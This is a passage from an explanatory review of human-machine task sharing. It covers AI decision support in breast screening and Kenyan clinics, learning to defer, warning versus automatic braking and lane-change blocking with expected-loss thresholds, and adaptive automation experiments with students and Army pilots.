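In the British GEMINI study, by contrast, if radiologists decided against recalling a woman but the AI result favored recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her case again, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

Alerts have had less effect on patients in general practice. AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks clinicians' notes at clinics in Kenya and warns them about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in a study that covered 39,849 visits according to OpenAI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed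 within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Poor advice was probably not the main obstacle. Experts reviewed the advice given with 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated 92% of it as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases, although a clinician in the room may know things that a reviewer doesn't.

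### Missing outcomes and changing people

Selective labels can make a system look better or worse than it is. If only the AI finds an old mammogram suspicious, the woman probably had no further tests, so researchers can't tell whether the AI found a cancer or raised a false alarm. The Spanish trial reduced this problem by applying both reading strategies to every woman, but its detection figures would still leave out cancers that both strategies missed.

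Following patients for longer catches some of those. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next appointment. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which established that the AI system was not meaningfully worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The drawback is that the software may have changed several times before the results arrive.

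A system already in use needs a steady supply of outcomes. Its operators can send people a random sample of the cases that the machine would normally decide, and compare the answers. This takes up some of the time that automation was supposed to save. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (2026) describes a model of human review by Lykouris and Weng (2025) that includes this trade-off. In the model, each review corrects any error and gives the classifier feedback, but the feedback arrives late and only for reviewed cases.

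Random checks would also help because people may behave differently once a machine takes some of their cases. Learning to defer relies on records of how well people did before that change. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether those records still apply. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure, based on real hospital cases. An AI estimated how likely each of three possible causes was. For some clinicians, it withheld the estimates that were likely to mislead them and displayed a message saying that it deferred to them.

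On these difficult decisions, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time with no AI, 50% when they saw the AI's wrong estimates and 55% when the AI deferred. The difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance. But clinicians failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases when the AI deferred, compared with 31% with no AI, a statistically significant difference. Some may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. A rejector trained on the clinicians' earlier decisions would have overestimated how many sick patients they would treat.

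Experience may reduce this effect. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the smaller increase.

People can adapt in ways that designers don't foresee. Some of the German radiologists used the AI software to get quickly through the scans it had marked as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis. Over a longer period, people may also lose skill on the kinds of cases the machine handles. Researchers have started to adapt the method to people whose accuracy changes, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), but a system can only track such changes if it keeps receiving the person's answers.

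The machine's accuracy can also change. When Google tried its mammography AI at 12 British sites, the new scans differed enough from the earlier data that the thresholds needed recalibrating, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### Rare cases and private knowledge

A rejector has to learn from a person's mistakes, and a competent person doesn't make many. If a disease appears in six or seven of 324 X-rays (2%), a radiologist who misses a third of those cases makes only about two such errors to learn from. Sun and colleagues had up to ten radiologists' readings for each image, but still had to pool them into a single imaginary reader to have enough data.

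Pooling makes sense if people tend to make the same mistakes, as the emergency doctors did with chest pain. For this reason, Madras and colleagues expected that a model trained on some decision-makers could work for others. But a pooled rule may take cases away from the one specialist who would have got them right. Sending every unfamiliar case to a person is a reasonable default, but it fails when the person is even less reliable than the machine, as with the unusual melanomas.

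The person may also have information that the model lacks. Learning to defer can partly account for this. If surgeons diagnose abdominal pain well because they can examine the patient, their good record will lead the rejector to send them more of these cases, even though it has no data from the examination. But it can't identify a particular patient whose grey skin reveals the diagnosis unless the notes mention the colour. If the machine has already decided that patient's case, perhaps nobody will examine the patient.

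An alert lets the person find out more. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which AI Consult prompted a Kenyan clinician named Njeri to check an infant's heart. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. The software had only the notes, and the diagnosis depended on someone listening to the child's chest.

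## When is acting better than warning?

Njeri had time to listen to the child's chest, so an alert was enough. A driver closing on stopped traffic may have two seconds to notice an alarm, work out what it means and brake. Automatic braking avoids that delay, but it also removes the driver's chance to ignore a false alarm.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared warning and acting in a probability model of two driving errors. In the first, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver fails to brake. In the second, the driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. A machine can correct the first error by braking for the driver, but correcting the second requires it to stop the driver from changing lanes.

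### A driver who doesn't brake

In the model, a computer first judges whether the road ahead is dangerous. If it seems dangerous, the computer checks whether the driver is braking, and steps in if not. It can get either judgment wrong. When the danger is real and the driver really isn't braking, the chances of preventing an accident are:

with a warning = chance of detecting the danger × chance of detecting the driver's inaction × chance that the driver responds

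with automatic braking = chance of detecting the danger × chance of detecting the driver's inaction

Suppose the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning. Automatic braking then prevents about 94% of the accidents (0.95 × 0.99) and a warning about 66% (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7). A warning can never prevent more accidents than automatic braking in this model, because it depends on the same two detections and also on the driver's response. However, the model overestimates the benefit of automatic braking, since it assumes that braking prevents the accident whenever the computer correctly activates it, even on ice.

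Warning systems and automatic braking systems activate falsely equally often, because both do so whenever the computer mistakes a safe road for a dangerous one, regardless of how the driver responds. A false warning annoys the driver and weakens trust in the system, while a false emergency stop may cause the car behind to hit this one.

The computer might also fail to detect that the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, because a modern car's electronics register when the brake pedal is pressed. If it happened, automatic braking would only make the car slow a little harder than the driver expected.

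Real dangers are rare, so the consequences of false activations matter a great deal. Suppose a driver isn't braking in 100,000 traffic situations, of which ten are dangerous, and the computer mistakes one safe situation in 1,000 for a dangerous one. Automatic braking and a warning system would each activate wrongly about 99 times. Automatic braking would prevent 9.4 accidents and the warning 6.6. The designer has to decide whether preventing about three more accidents justifies having 99 needless emergency stops instead of 99 false alarms.

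### How likely does failure have to be?

Inagaki and Sheridan do not put a price on either kind of mistake. One way to do so is to compare expected losses. The calculation here is only an illustration, with invented costs. Let p be the chance that the person will fail and have an accident unless the machine acts. Let q be the chance of an accident if the machine does act, L the loss from an accident, and c the cost of a needless takeover. Then:

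expected loss from doing nothing = pL

expected loss from acting = qL + (1 − p)c

The cost c applies only when the person would have coped, which has a chance of 1 − p. Acting is better when pL is greater than qL + (1 − p)c. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives the threshold:

act when p > (qL + c) ÷ (L + c)

If L is 1,000 and q is 0.01, the machine should act when p is above about 1.5% if the penalty for a needless takeover is 5, and above 17.5% if the penalty is 200. The lower penalty might represent gentle braking on an empty road, and the higher one an emergency stop with a lorry close behind. In the example with 100,000 situations, about 9% of activations responded to a real danger, which is enough to justify acting at the lower penalty but not at the higher one.

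Doing nothing is rarely the only alternative, however. Let r be the chance that a warned person responds in time, and w the cost of a false warning:

expected loss from warning = p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)w

act rather than warn when p > (qL + c − w) ÷ ((1 − r)L + c − w)

The table uses the same values of L and q, and assumes that the operator responds to 70% of warnings and that a false warning has a penalty of 1.

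| Cost of a needless takeover | Acting beats doing nothing when p is above | Acting beats warning when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 41.9% |

A fairly effective warning therefore makes takeover much harder to justify. If only 20% of people responded in time, the thresholds in the last column would fall to 1.7% and 20.9%. If at least 99% responded, takeover would never be better than warning, because the machine has an accident 1% of the time. This is why the size of q matters, and regulators who certify aircraft collision-avoidance systems compare the risk of collision with and without the system.

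Here p is the chance of an accident, which is easy to confuse with the chance that the person is impaired and may be far lower. The US drunk-driving figures imply roughly one death for every 10,000 impaired trips, so p would be very small on any one trip even if a detector identified drunkenness perfectly. The case for stopping the car then depends on a death being an enormous loss and the stop being a small one.

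Engineers have also used this kind of reasoning outside transport. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a similar threshold for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in the calendar, depending on that probability and how bad a wrong guess would be. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, how good or bad each outcome would be, and how common failures are.

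In practice, the consequences of acting or not acting are much harder to estimate than they appear in the algebra, and they change from moment to moment. A car with a rear-facing radar could detect whether another vehicle is following closely and, if so, require stronger evidence before braking hard. But this would make its braking harder for the driver to predict.

### Waiting for better evidence

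A system can reduce its false activations by waiting, because a car that seems about to cut in may stay in its lane, and a driver who seems slow may already be moving a foot towards the brake. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting is worse for a warning than for automatic action, because the driver needs some of the remaining time to react.

At 80 km/h, a car braking hard (at 7 metres per second squared) takes about 35 metres to stop. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels another 33 metres before the brakes come on. A warning about a stationary car therefore has to sound at least 69 metres away, but automatic braking can start as late as 35 metres away. The extra 1.5 seconds give the computer time to collect more evidence and an attentive driver time to deal with the danger first.

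Sounding every warning early can make the warnings less effective. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, notes that drivers trust a system less when it often alerts them unnecessarily. In the threshold, more false warnings mean a lower r. Jones tested a cautious early alert followed by a more serious late one, and some versions also showed where the hazard was. In a simulator, drivers who had early alerts that showed the direction of the hazard avoided more dangerous situations than drivers who had only the late alert.

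Drivers also differ in what they regard as late. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that any single threshold can satisfy drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes an alarm that sounds when that particular driver would normally brake. In the hardest test, the car ahead braked at 0.65 g while the driver was distracted. Drivers had ten collisions in 200 trials without an alarm and three with the personalised one. They had none with an alarm that sounded earlier, based on stopping distance, but in related work some drivers who got early alarms began to wait for them before braking.

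Designers can also combine warning with action. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) proposes three layers of help. The system first helps the driver see and understand the traffic, then warns, and takes control only if the problem continues or time is running out. With the numbers from the braking example, 70% of correctly warned drivers would brake themselves and the system would brake for the other 30%. The combination could still prevent 94% of accidents, with far fewer takeovers, if the warning came early enough. The pause between warning and braking also gives the system time to detect a false alarm.

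Early Japanese automatic braking systems waited until the computer judged a crash unavoidable, then braked only to make it less severe. This was partly because regulators feared that drivers would pay less attention if the car could prevent crashes by itself. Waiting that long should make needless braking very rare, but it gives up most of the benefit of acting.

Gentle action can come much earlier than an emergency stop, which replaces a response that the person has failed to make. Saito and colleagues tested automatic slowing near blind spots on public roads with 108 older and younger drivers. The lower speed gave drivers time to check the blind spots and made them more wary of possible hazards. Gentle action also lowers c, since slowing down slightly for a corner that turns out to be clear does little harm.

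### Blocking a lane change

When the driver is about to do something dangerous, the computer works in the opposite order, first looking for signs of a lane change and then checking whether the other lane is clear. The signs can appear early. Itoh reports that truck drivers in a simulator looked at the side mirror much more often starting about ten seconds before they changed lanes.

The machine can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). Hard protection prevents an accident whenever the computer correctly detects both the lane change and the other car. For soft protection or a warning to work, the driver must also abandon the lane change after feeling the resistance or hearing the warning.

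Suppose the computer detects 90% of lane changes and 95% of dangerous cars, and that 80% of drivers give way to a stiff wheel and 70% to a warning. Hard protection would then prevent about 86% of accidents, soft protection 68% and a warning 60%. Soft protection would prevent almost as many accidents as hard protection if nearly everyone gave way to the stiff wheel.

As with braking, the false interventions are equally frequent but not equally harmful. If the lane is actually clear, hard protection makes the driver miss a safe lane change, while soft protection lets the driver push through. A false warning is probably the least inconvenient of the three. But when the driver doesn't intend to change lanes, a silent block can be better than a warning, because the driver would hear a false warning but wouldn't notice a block without turning the wheel.

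A block can also wait for clearer evidence of the driver's intent than a warning can. A driver who checks the mirror repeatedly may just be careful, so a warning based on glances will sometimes annoy attentive drivers. In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh compared soft and hard protection that intervened once the driver was steering into danger.

### What drivers did in the simulator

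Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, studied both kinds of error with ten students in a driving simulator. The students drove at about 80 km/h while doing a simple sum every three seconds, which was meant to reduce their awareness of the traffic. In one scenario, roadworks closed their lane, and a faster car was in their blind spot as they moved over. In another, a car cut in front of them and braked sharply. They drove each scenario without help, with spoken warnings, and with a system that cancelled their steering or applied the brakes by itself.

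The warning and the block each prevented most of the lane-change collisions. Students rated them about equally effective but found the warning more acceptable. For braking, they rated the warning and automatic braking about equal in effectiveness and acceptability. Inagaki and Itoh therefore preferred automatic braking when a driver fails to slow down and a warning when a driver starts an unsafe lane change.

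The table gives collisions as a share of dangerous situations in this experiment and later ones. The hazards varied, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | No help | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection or automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inagaki and Itoh, lane change | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | not tested | 3 of 20 |
| Inagaki and Itoh, braking | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | not tested | 0 of 20 |
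| Itoh, lane change | 18 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | not tested |
| Muslim and Itoh, hazards the system could detect | 27 of 40 | not tested | 10 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Muslim and Itoh, including hazards it could not detect | not tested | not tested | 39 of 96 | 43 of 96 |

In the first row, hard protection did slightly worse than a warning, although the model predicts it will do at least as well. With only ten drivers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

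Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the students disliked the block because people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that forbids what they want to do. They recommend letting the driver override the machine, as soft protection does. However, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) found in *Support by Warning or by Action* that drivers accepted a system that acted on its own initiative as long as it could not surprise them. A steering wheel that suddenly has no effect is probably more surprising than brakes that come on when a crash is imminent. If surprise is the real problem, a clear signal might help as much as an override.

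Later results make it less likely that drivers dislike blocking in general. In simulator tests with a car hidden in the blind spot, drivers accepted hard protection as readily as soft. They may accept a block more easily when they can see afterwards that they had missed something.

In the experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan relied on, the computer also never misjudged the traffic or the driver, so participants rated automatic braking without experiencing a needless emergency stop. Designers can therefore learn little from these ratings about how drivers would feel after repeated false activations in everyday driving.

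### Soft and hard protection compared

Drivers can override soft protection, so its safety depends on their understanding why the wheel has stiffened. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, found that soft protection reduced accidents but that mistaken reasoning could undermine it. In the experiment that Itoh describes, some drivers could see one car far back in the mirror while another was hidden in the blind spot. One driver crashed with soft protection on, apparently after assuming that the wheel had stiffened because of the distant car.

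Muslim and Itoh's second experiment compared the two more directly. Forty drivers, in four equal groups, met cars in four positions around them. Soft protection made the wheel take several times the normal force to turn, but drivers still collided in 10 of 40 dangerous lane changes. Hard protection took over the steering and prevented collisions in all 40. A mixed system used hard protection only when the other car was in the blind spot and soft protection elsewhere. Drivers with this system collided in 5 of 40 lane changes, and drivers trusted it more than full hard protection.

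These conditions favored the machine because the simulator's screens did not show the blind spot, so even a careful driver could not have seen a car there. On a real road, a driver who turned to look might have good reason to push through the resistance. Hard protection makes most sense when the machine has information that the person cannot get in time, and the mixed system roughly followed that rule.

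### Where the assumptions fail

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors in the computer's two judgments are independent. This is reasonable for braking, since a radar fault need not affect the brake-pedal sensor. The assumption is more doubtful for lane changes if cameras monitor both the driver and the road. Suppose the computer wrongly detects a lane change 5% of the time and wrongly detects a danger 5% of the time. If the errors were independent, they would coincide 0.25% of the time, but if one fault caused both, they could coincide up to 5% of the time.

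The machine may also fail when the driver does. Low sun, for example, can dazzle both a person and a camera. Suppose a computer detects 95% of all dangers but only 60% of those in low sun, which make up a tenth of the total. If half of all drivers' failures to brake happen in low sun, the computer will detect only about 79% of the dangers that drivers miss, so automatic braking would prevent about 79% of those accidents, compared with 94% in the original example. It would still prevent more accidents than a warning, because the warning depends on the same detection, but the computer's average accuracy would overstate the benefit of both.

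A second assumption is that the computer knows the right action once it has read the situation correctly. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), gives a counterexample. A driver is about to change lanes while a car approaches from behind, and a tanker full of petrol ahead brakes suddenly. If even full braking cannot prevent a collision with the tanker, moving into the other lane may be the driver's best chance. Hard protection would correctly detect the approaching car but still keep the driver behind the tanker.

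Muslim and Itoh's first experiment included a similar hazard. The car ahead sometimes stopped suddenly after the driver or the system abandoned a lane change, and the system could not detect this. In other tests, a fast car approached from beyond the system's range. Across all the hazards, 24 drivers with soft protection had 39 collisions in 96 dangerous situations, and 24 with hard protection had 43. The difference is too small to show that being able to override the system helped, though in principle it should have when the system was wrong. Drivers in both groups assumed that the system was completely reliable, so those who could override it may have had no reason to. The type of protection also makes no difference when the system fails to detect a hazard, because it then does nothing.

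The driver's response is also a fixed number in the model. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, followed 42 drivers through four weekly sessions with the mixed system. They had 77 collisions in 168 dangerous lane changes without help and 26 the first time they used the system. After training with an illustrated manual they had 8, and after practical training with an instructor they had none. The system stayed the same, so most of the later improvement must have come from the drivers.

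Training may not explain all of the improvement, because the drivers met the same four kinds of hazard every week and may have learned to expect them. The researchers could not separate the effect of training from that of experience. In everyday driving, people may also adapt to the system by watching the road less. Even in the final session, the car came within two seconds of a collision in 18 of 42 blind-spot tests. The system had taken over the steering, but the driver still controlled the speed.

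## What happens in experiments when a system takes tasks over?

A relief system, unlike emergency braking, takes over one task while the operator carries on with the others. Researchers often test such systems with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of computer tasks that NASA developed to resemble cockpit work. Participants use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, watch gauges for faults, pump fuel between tanks and, in some versions, answer radio calls. The software can take over one task, usually the joystick task, and the researchers measure how well people do the rest.

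People usually cope better with two tasks than with three, but an ordinary autopilot could also take a task off their hands. Adaptive automation is worth its extra complexity only if help works better when it is well timed. To test that, researchers need a comparison group that gets similar help at other times.

### Does the timing matter?

Wilson and Russell (2007) varied when people received automated help in a simulation of uncrewed aircraft. In one condition the help came on when a classifier detected overload from people's bodily signals, and in another it came on at random times. People performed better when the help followed their signals, which is some of the most direct evidence that timing matters.

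Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used an even closer comparison and found much less. In their first experiment, 40 students did the NASA tasks. Half of them wore EEG electrodes that controlled the automation through an index of how engaged they were:

engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Each term is the strength of the brain waves in one frequency band. Beta waves (13 to 22 cycles a second) are the fastest of the three and tend to strengthen when people are alert. For half the students, the software automated the tracking task when engagement rose too high and gave it back when engagement fell too low. Each student in the other half received the exact schedule of switches from someone in the first half, so both groups had the same amount of help, but only the first group's help depended on their own brain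 waves.

Students whose own signals controlled the switching detected more faults (87% against 77%) and rated their workload slightly lower, but they did slightly worse at tracking and fuel management. None of these differences was statistically significant. The only sign of a benefit was better situation awareness among students with complacent attitudes to automation.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Bailey and colleagues excluded four students who could not manage the tasks, which left about 18 in each group. With so few people, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of nearly one standard deviation or more. The index also measures engagement rather than overload, so the software took over the tracking task when people were concentrating hard, whether or not they were struggling.

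Earlier experiments with the same kind of index looked more encouraging, but their comparisons were weaker. Freeman's group compared the rule with its reverse, which pushed engagement towards extremes. Tracking was better under the normal rule, but this may be partly because the reversed rule made it worse. Prinzel's group found that tracking was about 15% better than with no automation, but this could be due to the help itself and not its timing.

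The same doubt applies to a more realistic test by Aricò and colleagues (2016). Twelve student air traffic controllers in Toulouse handled simulated traffic while software estimated their workload from EEG and switched on extra support when the estimate was too high. The support came on mostly in demanding periods and reduced the students' workload. But the study compared this with having no adaptive support, so it doesn't show whether the same support would have worked as well at other times.

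In Kaber and Endsley (2004), software switched a control task between manual and automatic on a set schedule, regardless of the operator's condition. Performance on this main task depended mostly on how much of the work the automation did while it was on. The scheduled periods of automation helped people with a second task, monitoring a gauge, and helped more when the automation ran for longer. A timer can provide this benefit of switching without any sensors.

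### The average of 35 experiments

Small experiments like these are easier to interpret together. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 that compared flexible automation with manual control or fixed automation. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores normally vary.

| Outcome | Average improvement | 95% confidence interval |
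|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.35 means a typical person with flexible automation performs better than about 64% of people without it. For workload, the typical person with flexible automation has a lower load than 69% of people without it. These gains are useful, but an experiment would need about 130 people in each of two separate groups to detect the performance gain reliably. Johnson also reports an average increase in trust of 0.40, which is less certain, but gives no interval for it.

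The averages do not show whether the system or the operator should decide when to switch, because Johnson pooled both arrangements. They also mix comparisons with manual control and comparisons with fixed automation, so part of the reduction in workload may come from having some automation instead of none.

The safety result is the hardest to interpret. Laboratory studies rarely produce accidents, so most of the measures were indirect, such as situation awareness or how quickly people responded when the automation failed. These are probably related to safety, but an improvement of 0.30 in awareness scores can't be converted into a specific reduction in crashes.

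Johnson does not list the 35 studies or give figures for how much their results disagreed, so other researchers would struggle to check the averages. Johnson also reports, without giving numbers, that triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest gains, those based on events came next, and those based on performance were the weakest and least consistent. Only two studies tested people's manual skills afterwards, and one of them found a slight decline.

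### When people choose for themselves

In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to switch, so the system doesn't have to infer the operator's mental state. Bailey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with another 40 students. Half could press the space bar whenever they wanted the software to do the tracking for ten seconds. The others again received someone else's schedule and had no control over it.

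The students with the button managed the fuel worse, with an average error of 183 compared with 128 for the students without a choice. They also rated their workload higher, at 73 out of 100 compared with 61. Both differences were statistically significant. Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to ask for help had become an extra task, as Rouse's dilemma would predict. Most students barely used the button and had the tracking automated only about 7% of the time.

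Students who pressed the button more often also tracked worse and reported more workload. This does not prove that pressing it was harmful, since students who were struggling had more reason to press it. The comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence, but it applies to a particularly demanding kind of choice, because the help ended after ten seconds and students who wanted more had to keep noticing that they needed it and press again.

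Bailey and colleagues also compared the students who had the button with those whose brain signals had controlled the automation in the first experiment. Workload ratings were 20% lower with the brain-based system, and performance did not differ significantly. This is a weaker comparison because the groups took part in separate experiments.

Sauer and colleagues (2012) found less negative results for letting people choose the level of automation. People ran a simulated process plant, in noise and in quiet. Each person used one of three kinds of automation, which changed its level of help after certain events, after the person's performance dropped, or when the person asked. None of the three was clearly best for performance. People who controlled the automation themselves managed the plant more actively and felt more confident. Those whose automation responded to drops in performance reported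 the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

Johnson suggests that operators may worry about "being taken over" when they falter. If so, taking over when performance drops can add to the strain it is meant to relieve, because operators learn from every takeover that they have just done badly. When brain waves trigger the takeover, operators don't learn this and may not know why it happened.

The two experiments also differed in pace. A process plant usually changes slowly enough for an operator to think about whether to ask for help. A drifting circle needs constant correction, so deciding leaves less time for the task. Letting the operator choose may therefore disrupt the task less in a control room than in a cockpit during a difficult approach, though neither experiment tested this directly.

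### When the system asks first

A voluntary handoff makes the choice easier, because the operator only has to answer a proposal. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Army, compared voluntary and forced handoffs. Twenty-four qualified Army pilots, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, each did four ten-minute sessions in which they tracked a target, responded to warning lights, answered radio calls and managed fuel. The sessions covered every combination of the two handoff methods and two displays, in an order that varied between pilots.

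The software used workload scores, not sensors, to decide when a pilot needed help. Before the experiment, the researchers calculated a score for each of the 192 possible combinations of tasks with IMPRINT, a program that estimates how much simultaneous tasks interfere with each other. During a session, the software looked up the score for the current combination. When the score crossed an upper limit, the software chose the task whose removal would help most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it chose a task to give back.

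In voluntary sessions, an on-screen switch changed colour to suggest the change, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In forced sessions, the software made the change itself, and the pilot could not reverse it or automate anything else. The automation was deliberately mediocre and scored about 80% on most tasks, similar to a novice or slightly better, so giving it every task was a poor strategy.

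To measure situation awareness, the researchers froze the screen from time to time and asked what was on it (perception), what it meant (comprehension) and what would happen next (projection). The table shows average results. An extra panel explained the automation in "transparent" sessions but not in "opaque" ones. Higher numbers are better, except for workload.

| Measure | Forced, opaque | Voluntary, opaque | Forced, transparent | Voluntary, transparent |
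|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (%) | 62 | 51 | 66 | 60 |
| Comprehension (%) | 70 | 85 | 57 | 82 |
| Projection (%) | 21 | 36 | 72 | 54 |
| Radio task (out of 100) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Voluntary handoffs raised average comprehension scores from 64% to 84%, which fits the idea that people understand a change better when they have agreed to it. But one of the comprehension questions was which tasks had recently been automated, and this was easier to answer for pilots who had worked the switches themselves. Pilots did worse on perception questions with voluntary handoffs, answering 56% correctly compared with 64% with forced ones, possibly because considering a suggestion took their eyes off the tasks.

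Consent appeared to affect performance as well as awareness, most clearly in the radio task, where scores averaged 44 with forced handoffs and 69 with voluntary ones. Pilots who could refuse a handoff may have avoided changing over in the middle of a call. But the averages combine the pilots' work with the automation's, so some of the gain could come from handing over the radio at better times, or more often.

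Vogl and colleagues also concluded that voluntary handoffs increased trust. They based this mainly on where pilots looked, taking less watching of an automated task as a sign of more trust. With voluntary handoffs, an average of 13% of the measured gaze time on the fuel task fell in periods when the task was automated, compared with 26% with forced handoffs. Pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire hardly differed between the two conditions.

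The difference may have other causes. If the system takes over a task without asking, the pilot may look at it to find out who is doing it, out of confusion rather than distrust. The figure could also fall if pilots left the fuel task on automatic for less of the session. Watching less is not necessarily good when the automation is right only about 80% of the time.

Consent did not clearly reduce workload. Pilots' own ratings were almost the same with both methods, and ten workload measures analysed together showed no significant overall difference. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, choosing made the work feel harder, probably because the students had to notice for themselves that they needed help, while the pilots only had to respond to a coloured switch.

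Two features of the Army study may have affected how useful consent appeared. A task model triggered the help, which avoided the errors a real sensor would often make in reading a pilot's body. With a less reliable trigger, being able to refuse would matter more, because the operator could reject unneeded help. But the pilots were also alert and had slept for more than seven and a half hours on average, so they could readily consider a suggestion, whereas an exhausted pilot might ignore the switch altogether.

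The forced condition was also unusually strict, because these pilots had no way to take a task back. Auto GCAS also acts without asking, but it lets the pilot end the manoeuvre. The results therefore show that asking first has advantages over giving people no control, but not whether it has advantages over acting first and letting the operator cancel.

### How much should the system explain?

Many researchers assume that automation should come with an explanation. Johnson recommends that every adaptive system show what it is doing and preferably why, with a message such as "Assisting because high workload detected". Without such a message, people may mistake a deliberate change for a fault. One study in Johnson's review found that a simple display like this helped people use an automated aid correctly.

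The Army pilots' transparent display was much more elaborate. A panel graphed the estimated workload and the limits at which the software would act, and pilots could use it to adjust some of how the software made decisions. Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload, contrary to their expectation, because it was one more thing to look at during a busy task. They recommended hiding it by default and showing it only in training, in quiet periods or when the pilot asks for it.

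Only two individual workload measures, multitasking efficiency and responses to the warning lights, differed significantly between the displays. Vogl and colleagues write that the transparent display made both worse, but in their table of averages both are better with it. Pilots rated their own workload 61 out of 100 with either display.

The situation awareness results contain the same contradiction. According to the text, pilots foresaw events better with the opaque display, but on the questions that tested this they averaged 29% with that display and 63% with the transparent one. Either the averages or the interpretation must be the wrong way round. The text matches the averages only for comprehension, which was better with the opaque display (78%) than with the transparent one (70%).

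The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations increase workload. The displays made some difference, but its direction is uncertain until someone resolves the contradiction. The transparent panel also combined information with extra control over the software, so even a clear result would not show which one caused it.

The recommendations from Johnson and from the Army conflict less than they seem to. Any operator would want to know that the software is now handling the fuel, and a small sign can show this at a glance. A moving graph with adjustable settings gives details that a pilot may not have time to explore. A reasonable design would always show who is doing each task and hide the details of the calculation until the operator wants them. None of these experiments tested that combination against both extremes.

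### The half-minute after a switch

Even a well-timed and well-explained switch may take some effort to adjust to. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, studied this in three experiments with 40 people each. In the third, participants worked on the NASA tasks for 20 minutes, split into four equal segments. Each segment combined light or heavy work with manual or automatic tracking. The changes came at fixed times, regardless of how the participant was doing.

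Pupils were wider in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before it, which suggests that people were working harder. When Rowan compared a full minute on either side, the difference was no longer significant, and pupil width depended instead on whether the tracking was manual. Rowan concluded that a switch adds workload for about half a minute, even when it is meant to reduce workload.

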